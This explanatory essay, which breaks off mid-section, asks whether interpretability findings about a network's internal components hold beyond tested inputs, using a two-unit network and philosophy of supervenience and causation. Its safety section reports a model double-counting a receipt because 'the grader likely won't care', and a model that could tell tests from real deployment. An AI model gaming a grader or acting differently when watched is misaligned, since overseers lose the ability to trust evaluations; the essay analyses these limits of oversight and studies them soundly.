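# Whether a model's internal states determine its behaviour beyond the inputs tested

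## The question and a two-unit example

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, which are its internal states. Interpretability research studies these states to explain what networks do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares one branch of this research, mechanistic interpretability, to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

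A typical finding in this field links part of a network to a behaviour. For example, a certain group of internal values makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Researchers reach such findings by running the network on a sample of inputs. The findings may not hold for inputs unlike those in the sample, a problem that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as unsolved.

### The parts of a network

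The adjustable constants are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them by running the network on a large body of data and automatically changing the weights little by little to improve the outputs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, often have billions of weights. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that this leaves even the people who trained a model unsure how it works.

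Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes anew for every input, while the weights stay the same. The network computes them in layers. The input is a₀ = x, the first layer computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on up to the last layer, whose activations are the output y. This notation is slightly simplified from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. A unit, or neuron, is a single number within a layer. In a common design, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

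Most current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a layer of ordinary units. Each attention layer and MLP adds its results to a running total for each token, which starts as the token's embedding. Elhage and colleagues named this total the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. After the last block, the unembedding step converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

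An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, moving information from one token to another. Millière and Buckner describe the steps in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the second token's value the head passes to the first. A head might in this way carry information from a name to a pronoun later in the sentence. Each head adds its output to the residual stream separately, so researchers can ask what the model would do without a particular head.

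A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that prompts a model usually refuses can still yield usable harmful instructions after enough attempts. The random draw happens outside the network, so an account of internal states can explain why a token had a probability of 2 per cent, but not why that token came up on a given occasion. In what follows, a language model's "output" means the next-token probabilities, which the weights and the text so far determine.

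### Tested inputs and all the others

Every experimental finding about a network rests on some collection of inputs. The observed distribution consists of the inputs on which researchers have tested a claim, together with how often each kind occurs among them. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that this collection lacks or hardly ever produces. For a study of refusal that used only English prompts, a request in Zulu is out-of-distribution. (Much of the literature uses the term relative to the training data instead. The two uses can come apart, because a model may have met thousands of Zulu texts in training that no later test included.)

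According to Jones and colleagues, a typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. This difference in size is enough for tests to miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests will miss the problem about 99 times out of 100, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about 10,000 harmful answers daily. Jones and colleagues showed that developers can partly correct for this by measuring how close the worst test queries come to failure and extrapolating. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, so their results don't establish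 what happens when users send new kinds of queries.

Neural networks perform worse on out-of-distribution inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this drop to training, which rewards low error on a particular dataset whether the network achieves it with a sound method or by relying on accidental regularities in that dataset.

### Two questions about dependence

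A network's output depends on its internal state as a whole, and showing this doesn't require an experiment. Each layer in the simple scheme above receives only the previous layer's activations, so two inputs that produce identical activations at one layer must produce the same output. Philosophers call such a relation supervenience, meaning that the output cannot differ unless the internal state does. In a blog post on causal explanation, the Stanford AI Lab described deep learning models as closed and deterministic, so that researchers know every causal link inside them exactly.

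A language model's output always depends on its whole internal state, but knowing this explains less than one might expect. Somebody could write out the model as a single formula, but Millière and Buckner argue that the formula alone would be useless for explaining the model's behaviour in a specific context. People usually want to know whether the output depends on a particular component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular combination of its numbers that might stand for a concept such as "harmful". The simplest way to test this is ablation, in which the experimenter switches the component off and lets the rest of the computation run. The output may not depend on the component much. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers deactivated many attention heads of trained language models without much effect on important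 kinds of performance.

In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish the two questions. "The model refuses because of its internal representation of harm" may mean only that something inside the model causes the refusal, which has to be true. It may also mean that one identified direction causes the refusal whenever the model receives a harmful request, which is a strong empirical claim and might be false for half of all harmful requests. Evidence that something inside the model causes the refusal does not support this stronger claim.

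The Stanford post illustrates what the strong reading demands with a small network that adds three numbers without error. The proposal is that one of its hidden units stores the sum of the first two. To test this, the experimenter takes the unit's value on one input, inserts it during a run on another input, and checks whether the final sum changes as the proposal predicts. One success is evidence for the proposal, but establishing that the unit plays this role requires the network and the proposal to agree in this way on all inputs. Checking every input is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens.

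### A network with two units

A network small enough to work through by hand can have different answers to the component question for different inputs. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1)

y = ReLU(h1 − 5·h2)

The unit h1 equals x1 whenever x1 is positive. The unit h2 stays at zero until x2 exceeds 1 and rises from there. The output is h1 minus five times h2, or zero if that difference is negative, so a large x2 suppresses the output through h2.

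Suppose that researchers have tested this network only with x1 between 0 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 1. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 0.5, the output is 3. When they remove h1 (set it to zero), the output falls to 0. When they remove h2, nothing changes, because h2 was already zero. They find the same at every tested input where x1 is above 0, and they conclude that h1 produces the output and h2 contributes nothing. This conclusion is correct within the tested range. A million more tests in that range would all be consistent with it, and each would make it look better supported.

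If x2 rises to 3 while x1 stays at 3, the brake h2 is 2 and the output is ReLU(3 − 10) = 0. Removing h1 now changes nothing and removing h2 raises the output to 3, so the two units have switched roles. At x2 = 1.3, the brake is only partly on, with h2 = 0.3. The output is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and removing either unit changes it.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Output without h1 | Output without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
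| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When x1 is positive, only removing h1 matters if x2 is at most 1. Removing either unit matters if x2 is between 1 and 1 + x1/5, and only removing h2 matters above that range. With x1 = 3, the middle range runs from 1 to 1.6, so a tester who tried only whole-number values of x2 would miss it.

The weights are the same in all three rows of the table, and h1 and h2 together determine the output by the same formula in each row. But removing h1 changes the output for some inputs and not for others, so the output's dependence on h1, tested this way, is local.

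Experimenters can also change a unit's value instead of removing the unit. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 3, raising h1 from 3 to 12 would lift the output from 0 to 2. On the definition of causation that Millière and Buckner adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y (or the probabilities of its values) while everything else stays fixed. By that standard, h1 is a cause of the output even where removing it has no effect, and so is h2 in the tested range. If the researchers had set h2 to 0.4 at x1 = 3 and x2 = 0.5, the output would have dropped to 1 and they would have discovered the brake. However, none of their inputs produces that condition, and how much such an experiment reveals about ordinary behaviour is disputed.

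### Claims about inputs nobody has run

Developers look inside models partly because they cannot test every input. If they know the mechanism behind good behaviour in tests, they may hope to predict behaviour on untested inputs. The prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the mechanism still operates on those inputs, and that assumption failed for h1.

Joshi and colleagues consider an experiment in which overwriting the activations at one layer with fixed values changes how often a model refuses. In their view, this shows that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to novel jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. This limit matters most for jailbreaks because attackers deliberately search for inputs that the developer's tests left out.

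One remedy is to vary the inputs deliberately. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, warns of an illusion of understanding when researchers validate an explanation only on the distribution that produced it. It argues that an explanation should also predict behaviour under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could have imitated it. For the two-unit network, the decisive shift is easy to make by raising x2 above 1. In a language model, researchers have no list of inputs that includes the equivalent of x2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, adds that an intervention that steers one model on one task may not transfer to another model or setting. It regards such gaps as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

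The safety case for commercial models already includes evidence from their internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated investigator that used a tool for translating activations into short phrases. In an expense-auditing task, the tool decoded the phrase "the grader likely won't care" while the model was deciding to count one receipt twice, although neither the prompt nor the model's visible reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic ran the analysis on transcripts that its monitors had flagged as concerning, using activations from an earlier training snapshot. The finding may well be sound for those transcripts, but applying it to the released model on everyday requests requires extrapolating to different inputs and different weights.

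The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, met a related difficulty when it tested a pre-release version of Opus 5. The model did not sabotage safety research in the institute's unprompted tests, and it mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of them. When the testers asked it to tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions, however, it chose correctly in 95 per cent of pairs. The institute said it could not be confident that good results represented behaviour in deployment, because the model might recognise a test and act accordingly. An internal signal for "this is real use" could stay at zero in every test, as h2 does while x2 is below 1, and ablating it on the test transcripts would then have no effect. The institute did not report finding such a signal. It said it was unclear whether models can act on recognising a test without saying that they recognise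 it, but noted some evidence that they can.

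## What the architecture guarantees: supervenience

A network's output supervenes on its complete internal state for untested inputs as well as tested ones. Much of the philosophical work on supervenience is about how little such a relation implies.

Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett give the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005). A set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B if no two things can differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties. Their example is a forger who copies an El Greco painting down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical properties of the canvas. But El Greco did not paint the copy, and it is worth less at auction, so authorship and price do not supervene on those properties.

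According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the concept of supervenience comes from ethics. G. E. Moore used the concept in 1922 without using the word, which R. M. Hare used in 1952. Donald Davidson brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he proposed that two events cannot differ mentally if they are alike in every physical respect. Jaegwon Kim then distinguished several versions of the relation, beginning with *Concepts of supervenience* (1984).

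Supervenience is transitive. A network's output supervenes on its complete state, and the state supervenes on the input, so the output supervenes on the input. Supervenience need not be symmetric. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the output is 0 both when the hidden units are (3, 2) and when they are (0, 0), so the state does not supervene on the output.

### Complete states and components

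Let f be the function that a network computes with its weights fixed. A complete state S(x) is a set of internal values through which all influence of the input x on the output must pass. Let g be the rest of the computation, from those values to the output. Then:

f(x) = g(S(x))

If two inputs x and x′ produce the same complete state, g receives the same values both times:

S(x) = S(x′), therefore f(x) = g(S(x)) = g(S(x′)) = f(x′)

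The derivation uses no data. It applies to ordinary questions, to jailbreaks nobody has invented yet and to random strings of tokens.

A set of values is complete when every path from input to output in the network's wiring runs through it. In the two-unit network, the pair (h1, h2) meets this condition. So does the single number d = h1 − 5·h2, because the output is ReLU(d).

Neither unit determines the output alone. In the earlier table, h1 is 3 in all three rows while the output goes from 3 to 1.5 to 0. Similarly, when x2 = 0.5, h2 is 0 whether x1 is 1 or 3, but the output is 1 in one case and 3 in the other. McLaughlin and Bennett describe the logical pattern behind such cases, in which the property "P and Q" supervenes on the set containing P and Q, although neither P nor Q is enough to bring it about. If a model refused only requests that are both harmful and detailed, its refusals would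 likewise supervene on its representations of harm and detail together, but on neither separately.

A whole layer can also fail to be complete if a connection bypasses it. Suppose the two-unit network has an extra connection that adds x2 directly to the output:

y = ReLU(h1 − 5·h2 + x2)

When x1 = 3, the hidden layer is (3, 0) at both x2 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.8, but the outputs are 3.2 and 3.8 respectively. The layer state alone doesn't determine the output, so a complete state must also include x2.

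In a transformer, the residual stream carries the results of earlier layers past each attention layer and MLP, so the activations inside one MLP don't fully determine the output. The residual streams of all tokens between two blocks, taken in order, do determine the next-token probabilities, because the later blocks receive no other input. The last token's stream alone is usually not enough until after the final attention layer, because attention heads in later blocks may still move information into it from other tokens.

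### Why the guarantee is weak

The input also meets the definition of a complete state. Identical inputs give identical outputs, so S(x) can be x itself and g can be the entire network. The fact that a model's output supervenes on its internal state is therefore no evidence that the important computation happens at any particular place inside the model.

A constant output supervenes on anything. McLaughlin and Bennett point out that being identical to itself supervenes on being an antique, because no two things can differ in being identical to themselves. If a model refused every request it could ever receive, its refusals would supervene on each of its neurons, and also on unrelated facts such as the price of copper. Safety tests can come close to this case. When a model refuses all 1,000 requests in a test, its refusals there trivially supervene on each of its internal values, so the test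 cannot show which of them matters.

Complete states of large models raise the opposite problem, because they hardly ever repeat. The residual stream has thousands of numbers per token, and two different prompts are very unlikely to match in all of them. If no two inputs share a state, then every property of the input supervenes on the state, even properties the network never uses, such as whether the prompt contains an even number of letters.

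Researchers usually compare similar states rather than identical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* includes a version of supervenience in which things that are not largely different in their B-properties are not largely different in their A-properties either. The architecture does not guarantee this version for any useful meaning of "largely". In the two-unit network, a change of 0.1 in h2 can change the output by 0.5. A deep network can multiply such factors from layer to layer, so a small early difference may become a large difference in the output.

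Supervenience also doesn't imply causation. Campbel (1998), in *Reviving Psychophysical Supervenience*, credits Kim with showing that the familiar versions describe properties as varying together, but not as depending on one another. McLaughlin and Bennett agree, and give the example that every property supervenes on its own absence. Two things cannot differ in being red without differing in being not red, but being not red doesn't make anything red.

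The same gap appears if we add to the two-unit network a third hidden unit that computes h3 = ReLU(h1 − 5·h2) and has no outgoing connections. Its value equals the output on every possible input, so the output supervenes on it, but removing it would not change the output. An experimenter who only observed the network would find that h3 predicts the output perfectly, and would need to intervene to discover that it has no effect.

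The general reason is that whenever the output supervenes on S, there is some function g such that f(x) = g(S(x)). One can construct g by listing the output that accompanies each value of S. The network's later layers compute g when S is a complete state, but nothing in the network computes it when S is h3. McLaughlin and Bennett note that a supervenience claim does not explain why the pattern holds, and that philosophers therefore expect a separate explanation. In a network, any such explanation comes from the wiring diagram.

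### Mathematical, physical and accidental regularities

The word "cannot" in the definition can be stronger or weaker. The surface area of a perfect sphere supervenes on its volume, and would do so whatever the laws of nature were. McLaughlin and Bennett contrast this with the Wiedemann–Franz law in physics, which implies that two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity. They assume that this law could have been different, so the supervenience holds only under the actual laws of nature. Nearly everyone accepts that mental states supervene on physical states in some sense, but much of the debate about consciousness is over whether the laws of nature or something stricter makes this so.

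Like the sphere example, the statement that f(x) = f(x′) whenever S(x) = S(x′) is a theorem about a function, so it would be true even if nobody had ever built a computer to run it.

The behaviour of a chip in a data centre follows from physics. Engineers have designed the chip so that its voltages track the numbers in f, which they nearly always do. If radiation flips a bit in memory, the machine produces a different result. The theorem remains true, but the machine has briefly stopped computing f. Any claim about a deployed model therefore assumes, usually safely, that the hardware works.

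A regularity in a sample of inputs may have neither kind of necessity. Over the tested range of the two-unit network, where x2 never exceeds 1, the output always equals h1, so no two tested inputs with the same h1 have different outputs. This resembles supervenience, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* stresses that supervenience claims are not about properties that merely happen to be correlated at some time or place. The output differs from h1 whenever x2 exceeds 1 and x1 is positive. An engineer could guarantee the match by adding code that reduces any x2 above 1 to 1 before the network receives it. The unit h2 would then always be 0, and the output would have to equal h1 on every input, including those with untested values of x1.

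Without such a restriction, researchers have to find a regularity's range of invariance, the inputs and interventions over which it continues to hold.

### One model and its retrained versions

Kim's best-known distinction is between weak and strong supervenience. He stated it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been.

- A weakly supervenes on B if, within any one possible world, any two individuals with the same B-properties have the same A-properties.
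- A strongly supervenes on B if any two individuals with the same B-properties have the same A-properties, even when they are in different possible worlds.

McLaughlin and Bennett illustrate the difference with two people who make exactly the same assertions. If they live in the same world, either both have said something true or neither has. If they live in different worlds, the facts may differ, so one may have said many true things and the other none. Whether a person has asserted a truth therefore supervenes weakly, but not strongly, on what they have asserted.

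We can apply the distinction to neural networks by treating each setting of the weights as a possible world and each forward pass as an individual in it. This interpretation is not part of Kim's theory, whose worlds are far more than lists of weights. On this reading, the architecture guarantees weak supervenience, because within any one trained model, equal complete states give equal outputs. Strong supervenience fails because retraining can change the layers after the state. For example, if retraining changes the −5 in the two-unit network to −1, the output for the hidden state (3, 0.3) changes from 1.5 to 2.7.

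Philosophers who accept weak supervenience but deny strong supervenience need to explain why equal B-properties can go with different A-properties in different worlds but never within one world. Simon Blackburn called the restriction within one world a ban on mixed worlds and used it to argue against moral realism. For networks, the pattern is easy to explain, because all forward passes of one model use the same weights and a different model has different weights.

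*Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong* argues that weak and global supervenience are equivalent to strong supervenience for a large class of properties. McLaughlin and Bennett also consider weak and strong supervenience arguably equivalent when the A-properties are intrinsic, meaning that a thing has them regardless of its surroundings. The output that a hidden state leads to depends on the weights that follow, so it is not intrinsic to that state and this equivalence does not apply. Adding those weights to the base restores strong supervenience, but anyone reporting a result about activations would then have to name the exact version of the model, such as the training snapshot used in Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 5.

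### What else the output of a deployed model depends on

So far, "output" has meant the next-token probabilities for a given text. But users see whole replies and, increasingly, actions such as web searches or changes to files. These replies and actions depend on several things that a record of activations may leave out.

A model's internal state includes its cache. When a model writes a reply, the server stores the keys and values that the attention heads computed for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A researcher who records only the newest token's residual stream will miss this information. At a given block, the complete state for the next token consists of the newest token's stream and the cached keys and values that later blocks will read. The earlier text and the weights determine the cache, so it adds nothing to a supervenience base that already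 contains the full text and the weights.

The reply also depends on the random draw of each token. Computers usually make these draws with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. If the base includes the seed, the same text and seed give the same reply. Developers can also set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program always choose the most probable token.

In practice, replies vary even at temperature zero. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), to explain why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of an addition depend on the order of the steps. In an example from a forum summary of the post, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

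A common explanation for the variation was that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) reports that the post rejects this explanation, because a typical forward pass contains no additions whose order depends on which part finishes first. It attributes most of the variation to batching. Servers process requests from several users together, and the batch size changes with the load. A different batch size changes how the program carries out its calculations, which changes the rounding errors. The same happens on other kinds of processor. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and from that token on the replies may have little in common. The lab published code that removes the effect by making the calculations the same for every batch size.

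Batching means that the answer to one user can depend on how many other people are using the service. Philosophers use global supervenience to describe properties that depend on a thing's surroundings. A-properties globally supervene on B-properties if any two possible worlds with the same overall pattern of B-properties also have the same overall pattern of A-properties. Paull and Sider, whose argument McLaughlin and Bennett report, constructed a property M that an object has if it has P and some other object has Q. An object with P has M in a world where another object has Q, but lacks M in a world where nothing does. M therefore does not supervene on an object's own P and Q, but it does supervene on the pattern of P and Q across the whole world. If one treats a batch as a small world, a reply is like M. It may not supervene on its own request, but the replies together supervene on everything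 the server is processing.

The exact meaning of "the same overall pattern" turned out to need care. Later definitions match the members of one world with the members of another, and a matching preserves a set of properties if matched members are alike in those properties. Two batches of two requests each are enough to separate the three resulting forms:

| Form of global supervenience | Requirement whenever some matching preserves the B-properties | Error in a server that the form would still allow |
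|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some matching, perhaps a different one, preserves the A-properties | In the second batch, two users with different requests receive each other's replies |
| Intermediate | At least one matching preserves both | Two requests with identical states receive two different replies, the same two in both batches |
| Strong | Every matching that preserves the B-properties also preserves the A-properties | Neither of these |

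A server's replies could therefore "depend on its overall state" in the weak sense while users received the wrong answers.

When a model uses tools, search results and program outputs are added to its context as text, so the context still contains the whole input to each forward pass. But the starting prompt alone no longer determines what the model does over a whole task. The same request to book a flight can lead to different actions on Monday and Tuesday if the airline changes its prices in between.

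The supervenience base also includes the weights, as the retraining example showed. If a developer replaces the model behind a service without changing its name, users who send the same prompt before and after the change are comparing two different functions.

### Whether neurons leave features anything to cause

Interpretability researchers often explain behaviour with high-level features, such as a representation of harm, that supervene on many neurons. These explanations face an old objection from the philosophy of mind. If the neurons already determine what happens next, the features seem to have no causal role of their own.

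Kim developed the objection against non-reductive physicalism, a popular view of the mind on which mental properties supervene on physical properties without being identical to them. Suppose that a mental property M1, such as wanting a drink, appears to cause another mental property M2, and that their physical bases are P1 and P2. P1 is sufficient to cause P2, and P2 is sufficient for M2. Kim concluded that M1 does not cause M2 unless M1 is identical to something physical. If mental properties were separate causes, each of their effects would have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment, and Kim found this too implausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this the main argument against non-reductive views of mental causation.

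The two-unit network in its original form has a feature of this kind. Let M be 1 when h1 is greater than 5·h2 and 0 otherwise, so M records whether the signal is stronger than the brake. M supervenes on the two units, and many combinations of h1 and h2 give it the same value. For example, M is 1 at (3, 0.3), (1.5, 0) and (6.5, 1). The output is positive exactly when M is 1. Because h1 and h2 already determine the output, Kim's argument would leave M without any influence, even though it seems natural to say that the output is positive because the signal is stronger than the brake.

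Several philosophers hoped to answer Kim with James Woodward's interventionist theory, the source of the earlier definition of a direct cause (some intervention on X changes Y while everything else stays fixed). In Woodward's 2003 version, an intervention on X must affect Y only through X and must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X. Without these conditions, an experimenter who gave patients a drug and a better diet at the same time could wrongly credit the drug with their recovery.

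Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, turned the theory against the philosophers who relied on it. Applied to the small network, his argument runs as follows:

1. If M causes the output, there must be a possible intervention on M that is independent of every cause of the output acting by another route.
2. The units h1 and h2 cause the output. M is distinct from them and does not lie between them and the output, so they act by another route.
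3. M supervenes on h1 and h2, so nothing can change M without changing at least one of them.
4. No intervention on M can therefore be independent of h1 and h2.
5. M does not cause the output.

Leaving the units out of the causal model doesn't help, because the 2003 definition of an intervention applies to all causes, not only those the researcher has listed. Baumgartner thought the argument valid but did not accept its conclusion, because he held that whether high-level properties have effects is for science to find out, not for a definition to settle in advance. He took the argument to show that Woodward's theory and non-reductive physicalism cannot both be right as they stand.

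Shapiro and Sober had argued that a test of whether X causes Y should hold their common causes fixed but not the supervenience base of X. Holding the base fixed would mean asking what would happen if a feature changed while its neurons stayed the same, which is impossible. Baumgartner replied that this abandons Woodward's definition. If the theory applies only where proper interventions are possible, it can't be used to judge whether M is a cause, and people who believe in high-level causes want to say that such claims are true.

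Woodward came to agree with Shapiro and Sober about what to hold fixed. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argued that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about this, and in 2015 he proposed explicit exceptions for supervenience bases. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, holds that an intervention on a high-level variable simultaneously changes its lower-level realiser to fit the new value. The realiser is not a confounder, as the better diet was in the drug trial. On this account M does cause the output to be positive. Starting from (3, 2), an experimenter can change M from 0 to 1 and make the output positive either by removing h2, which gives an output of 3, or by raising h1 to 12, which gives an output of 2.

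*The causal efficacy of composites* (Blanchard, 2023) shows that the original problem also arises for the firing of a gun. The firing supervenes on the states of the gun's particles, and each particle has some physical influence on the exact state of the victim's body. By Baumgartner's reasoning, the firing would therefore not cause the death. The same reasoning would rule out neurons in a network as causes, since a unit's value supervenes on electrical charges in a chip. Anyone who rejects features as causes for this reason would have to reject neurons as well, so the argument is a poor basis for preferring explanations in terms of neurons.

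But Blanchard finds a new problem in Woodward's revision. He imagines a court that finds a defendant guilty only if all three judges vote to convict. Voting to convict makes the first judge nervous, even though she does not know the verdict. Some changes to the verdict involve changing her vote, which also affects her nerves. Since Woodward's revised theory lets the votes vary along with the verdict, it counts the verdict as a cause of her nervousness, when the only real cause is her own vote.

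The two-unit network has the same problem if we add a second output, z = h1. Raising h1 from 3 to 12 changes M from 0 to 1 and also changes z from 3 to 12. Under the revised theory, M therefore counts as a cause of z, although z does not depend on h2 or on the comparison that defines M. Changing M by removing h2 instead leaves z at 3.

One could exclude this case by requiring causes to be proportional to their effects, so that changes in the cause always go with changes in the effect. Under this requirement, M would still cause the first output to be positive but would no longer cause z. Blanchard and Woodward both reject proportionality as a general requirement. For example, shots at close range do not always kill, so the rule might imply that firing a gun at close range did not cause the victim's death.

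Polger and colleagues would allow a causal model to contain only variables that an experimenter could set independently of one another, which keeps M and the units out of the same model. Blanchard argues that this rule too leads either to excluding high-level causes or to crediting them with effects that belong to their parts. The more recent *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) answers a version of the exclusion argument based on causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link causes to probabilities. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, suggest replacing strict supervenience with a probabilistic form. That proposal has no obvious use for a feature that researchers define as a formula over activations, since the formula gives its value exactly.

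No experiment can decide whether a feature contributes something beyond its neurons, because changing the feature always changes some of the neurons. Experiments can, however, detect the error in Blanchard's court case. Suppose researchers increase a model's "harmfulness" feature and the model begins to refuse. They have changed many neurons, and a few of these may be responsible for the refusals. If the researchers produce the same increase through different neurons and the model refuses each time, they have better grounds for naming the feature as the cause.

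## How far a causal claim reaches

An experiment that changes a component, such as the "harmfulness" feature in the last example, can show that the component affects the output, but not how many inputs this is true for. James Woodward's and David Lewis's philosophical theories of causation help make that question precise.

### Two theories of causation

Woodward set out the interventionist account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Because its definition of a direct cause uses the word "some", a single effective intervention in a single set of circumstances is enough to satisfy it. A review of the book, *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, distinguishes direct causes from total and actual causes. In the two-unit network, where y = ReLU(h1 − 5·h2), the input x1 is a total cause of the output, because changing x1 changes y through h1. It is not a direct cause, because changing x1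 while holding h1 fixed does not change y. An actual cause is a particular value on a particular occasion, such as h1 = 3 when the output is 3.

In Lewis's account, a particular event e depends on another event c if two conditionals are true: if c occurred, e would occur, and if c did not occur, e would not occur. According to Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), Lewis held that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, since c also causes e when a chain of dependent events leads from c to e. If both events actually happened, Lewis's theory makes the first conditional true automatically, so e depends on c if e would not have happened without c.

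This test can miss a cause when a backup cause is present. If a rock breaks a bottle while a second person stands ready to break it, the bottle would have broken even without the rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that doubts about such cases, known as preemption, led Lewis to revise the theory fairly radically. An ablation can mislead in the same way if another component takes over from the one removed.

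The two accounts differ about h1 when the brake is on. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 3, removing h1 changes nothing, so by Lewis's simple test the output does not depend on it. By Woodward's definition h1 is still a cause, because raising it far enough changes the output. Lewis's test concerns what made a difference on this occasion, and Woodward's concerns what could make one. (Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions also separates the effects of interventions from what would have happened in a particular case.)

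### Four claims about one component

"Component Z affects the output" can mean at least four things. Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, and let f₀(x) be its output on x when an experimenter sets Z to zero. The effect of removing Z on that input is

E(x) = |f(x) − f₀(x)|

The four claims are:

- **Somewhere:** E(x) is above 0 for at least one possible input.
- **On average:** the mean of E(x) over the observed distribution is above 0.
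- **Throughout the sample:** E(x) is above 0 for every input in the observed distribution.
- **Everywhere:** E(x) is above 0 for every possible input.

Each claim follows from the one below it. If removing Z matters for every possible input, it matters for every tested input. The mean effect over the tested inputs is then positive, and a positive mean requires at least one input where removing Z matters. None of these inferences works in reverse.

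The vertical bars in the definition of E(x) stop positive and negative effects from cancelling out. Without them, a component that raised a refusal score by 1 on half of the tests and lowered it by 1 on the other half would have an average effect of 0, even though it changed the score every time. Even with the bars, an average doesn't show how the effect is spread across inputs. A mean effect of 1 can come from a change of 1 on every input, or from a change of 100 on one input in 100 and no change on the rest.

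For the two-unit network, suppose that the observed distribution contains all inputs with x1 between 1 and 3 and x2 between 0 and 1, all equally common. (The earlier range began at x1 = 0, where h1 is already zero and removing it cannot matter.)

| Claim | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere | True | True, for example at x1 = 3, x2 = 3 |
| On average | True, with a mean effect of 2 | False, with a mean effect of 0 |
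| Throughout the sample | True | False |
| Everywhere | False, for example at x1 = 3, x2 = 3 | False, for example at x1 = 3, x2 = 0.5 |

A different sample gives different results. If 90 per cent of the inputs are x1 = 3, x2 = 0.5 and the rest are x1 = 3, x2 = 3, removing h1 has an average effect of 2.7 but now matters for only some of the inputs. Removing h2 now has an average effect of 0.3. The network has not changed, so the average effect depends on both the network and the inputs sampled.

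The "everywhere" claim is so strong that it is false even for the whole hidden layer. Setting both units to zero makes the output 0, which changes nothing on inputs where the output was already 0. Yet the two units together are a complete state, and the output supervenes on them for every input.

A more lenient version of the test lets the experimenter choose a new value of Z for each input, and Z passes on that input if any value would change the output. The unit h1 passes on every possible input, because a large enough h1 overcomes any brake. The unit h2 now passes throughout the sample, since raising it to 0.4 always lowers the output there. But h2 still fails when x1 is zero or negative, because the output is then 0 for every value that h2 can reach by itself. Whether a dependence is local can therefore vary with the intervention, so a claim about a component is incomplete without the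 intervention used to test it.

### When the dependence stays but its form changes

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1.3, removing h1 still lowers the output, but by 1.5 instead of 3, so the rule "the output equals h1" no longer holds. Part of the rule still holds, because each further increase in h1 raises the output by the same amount.
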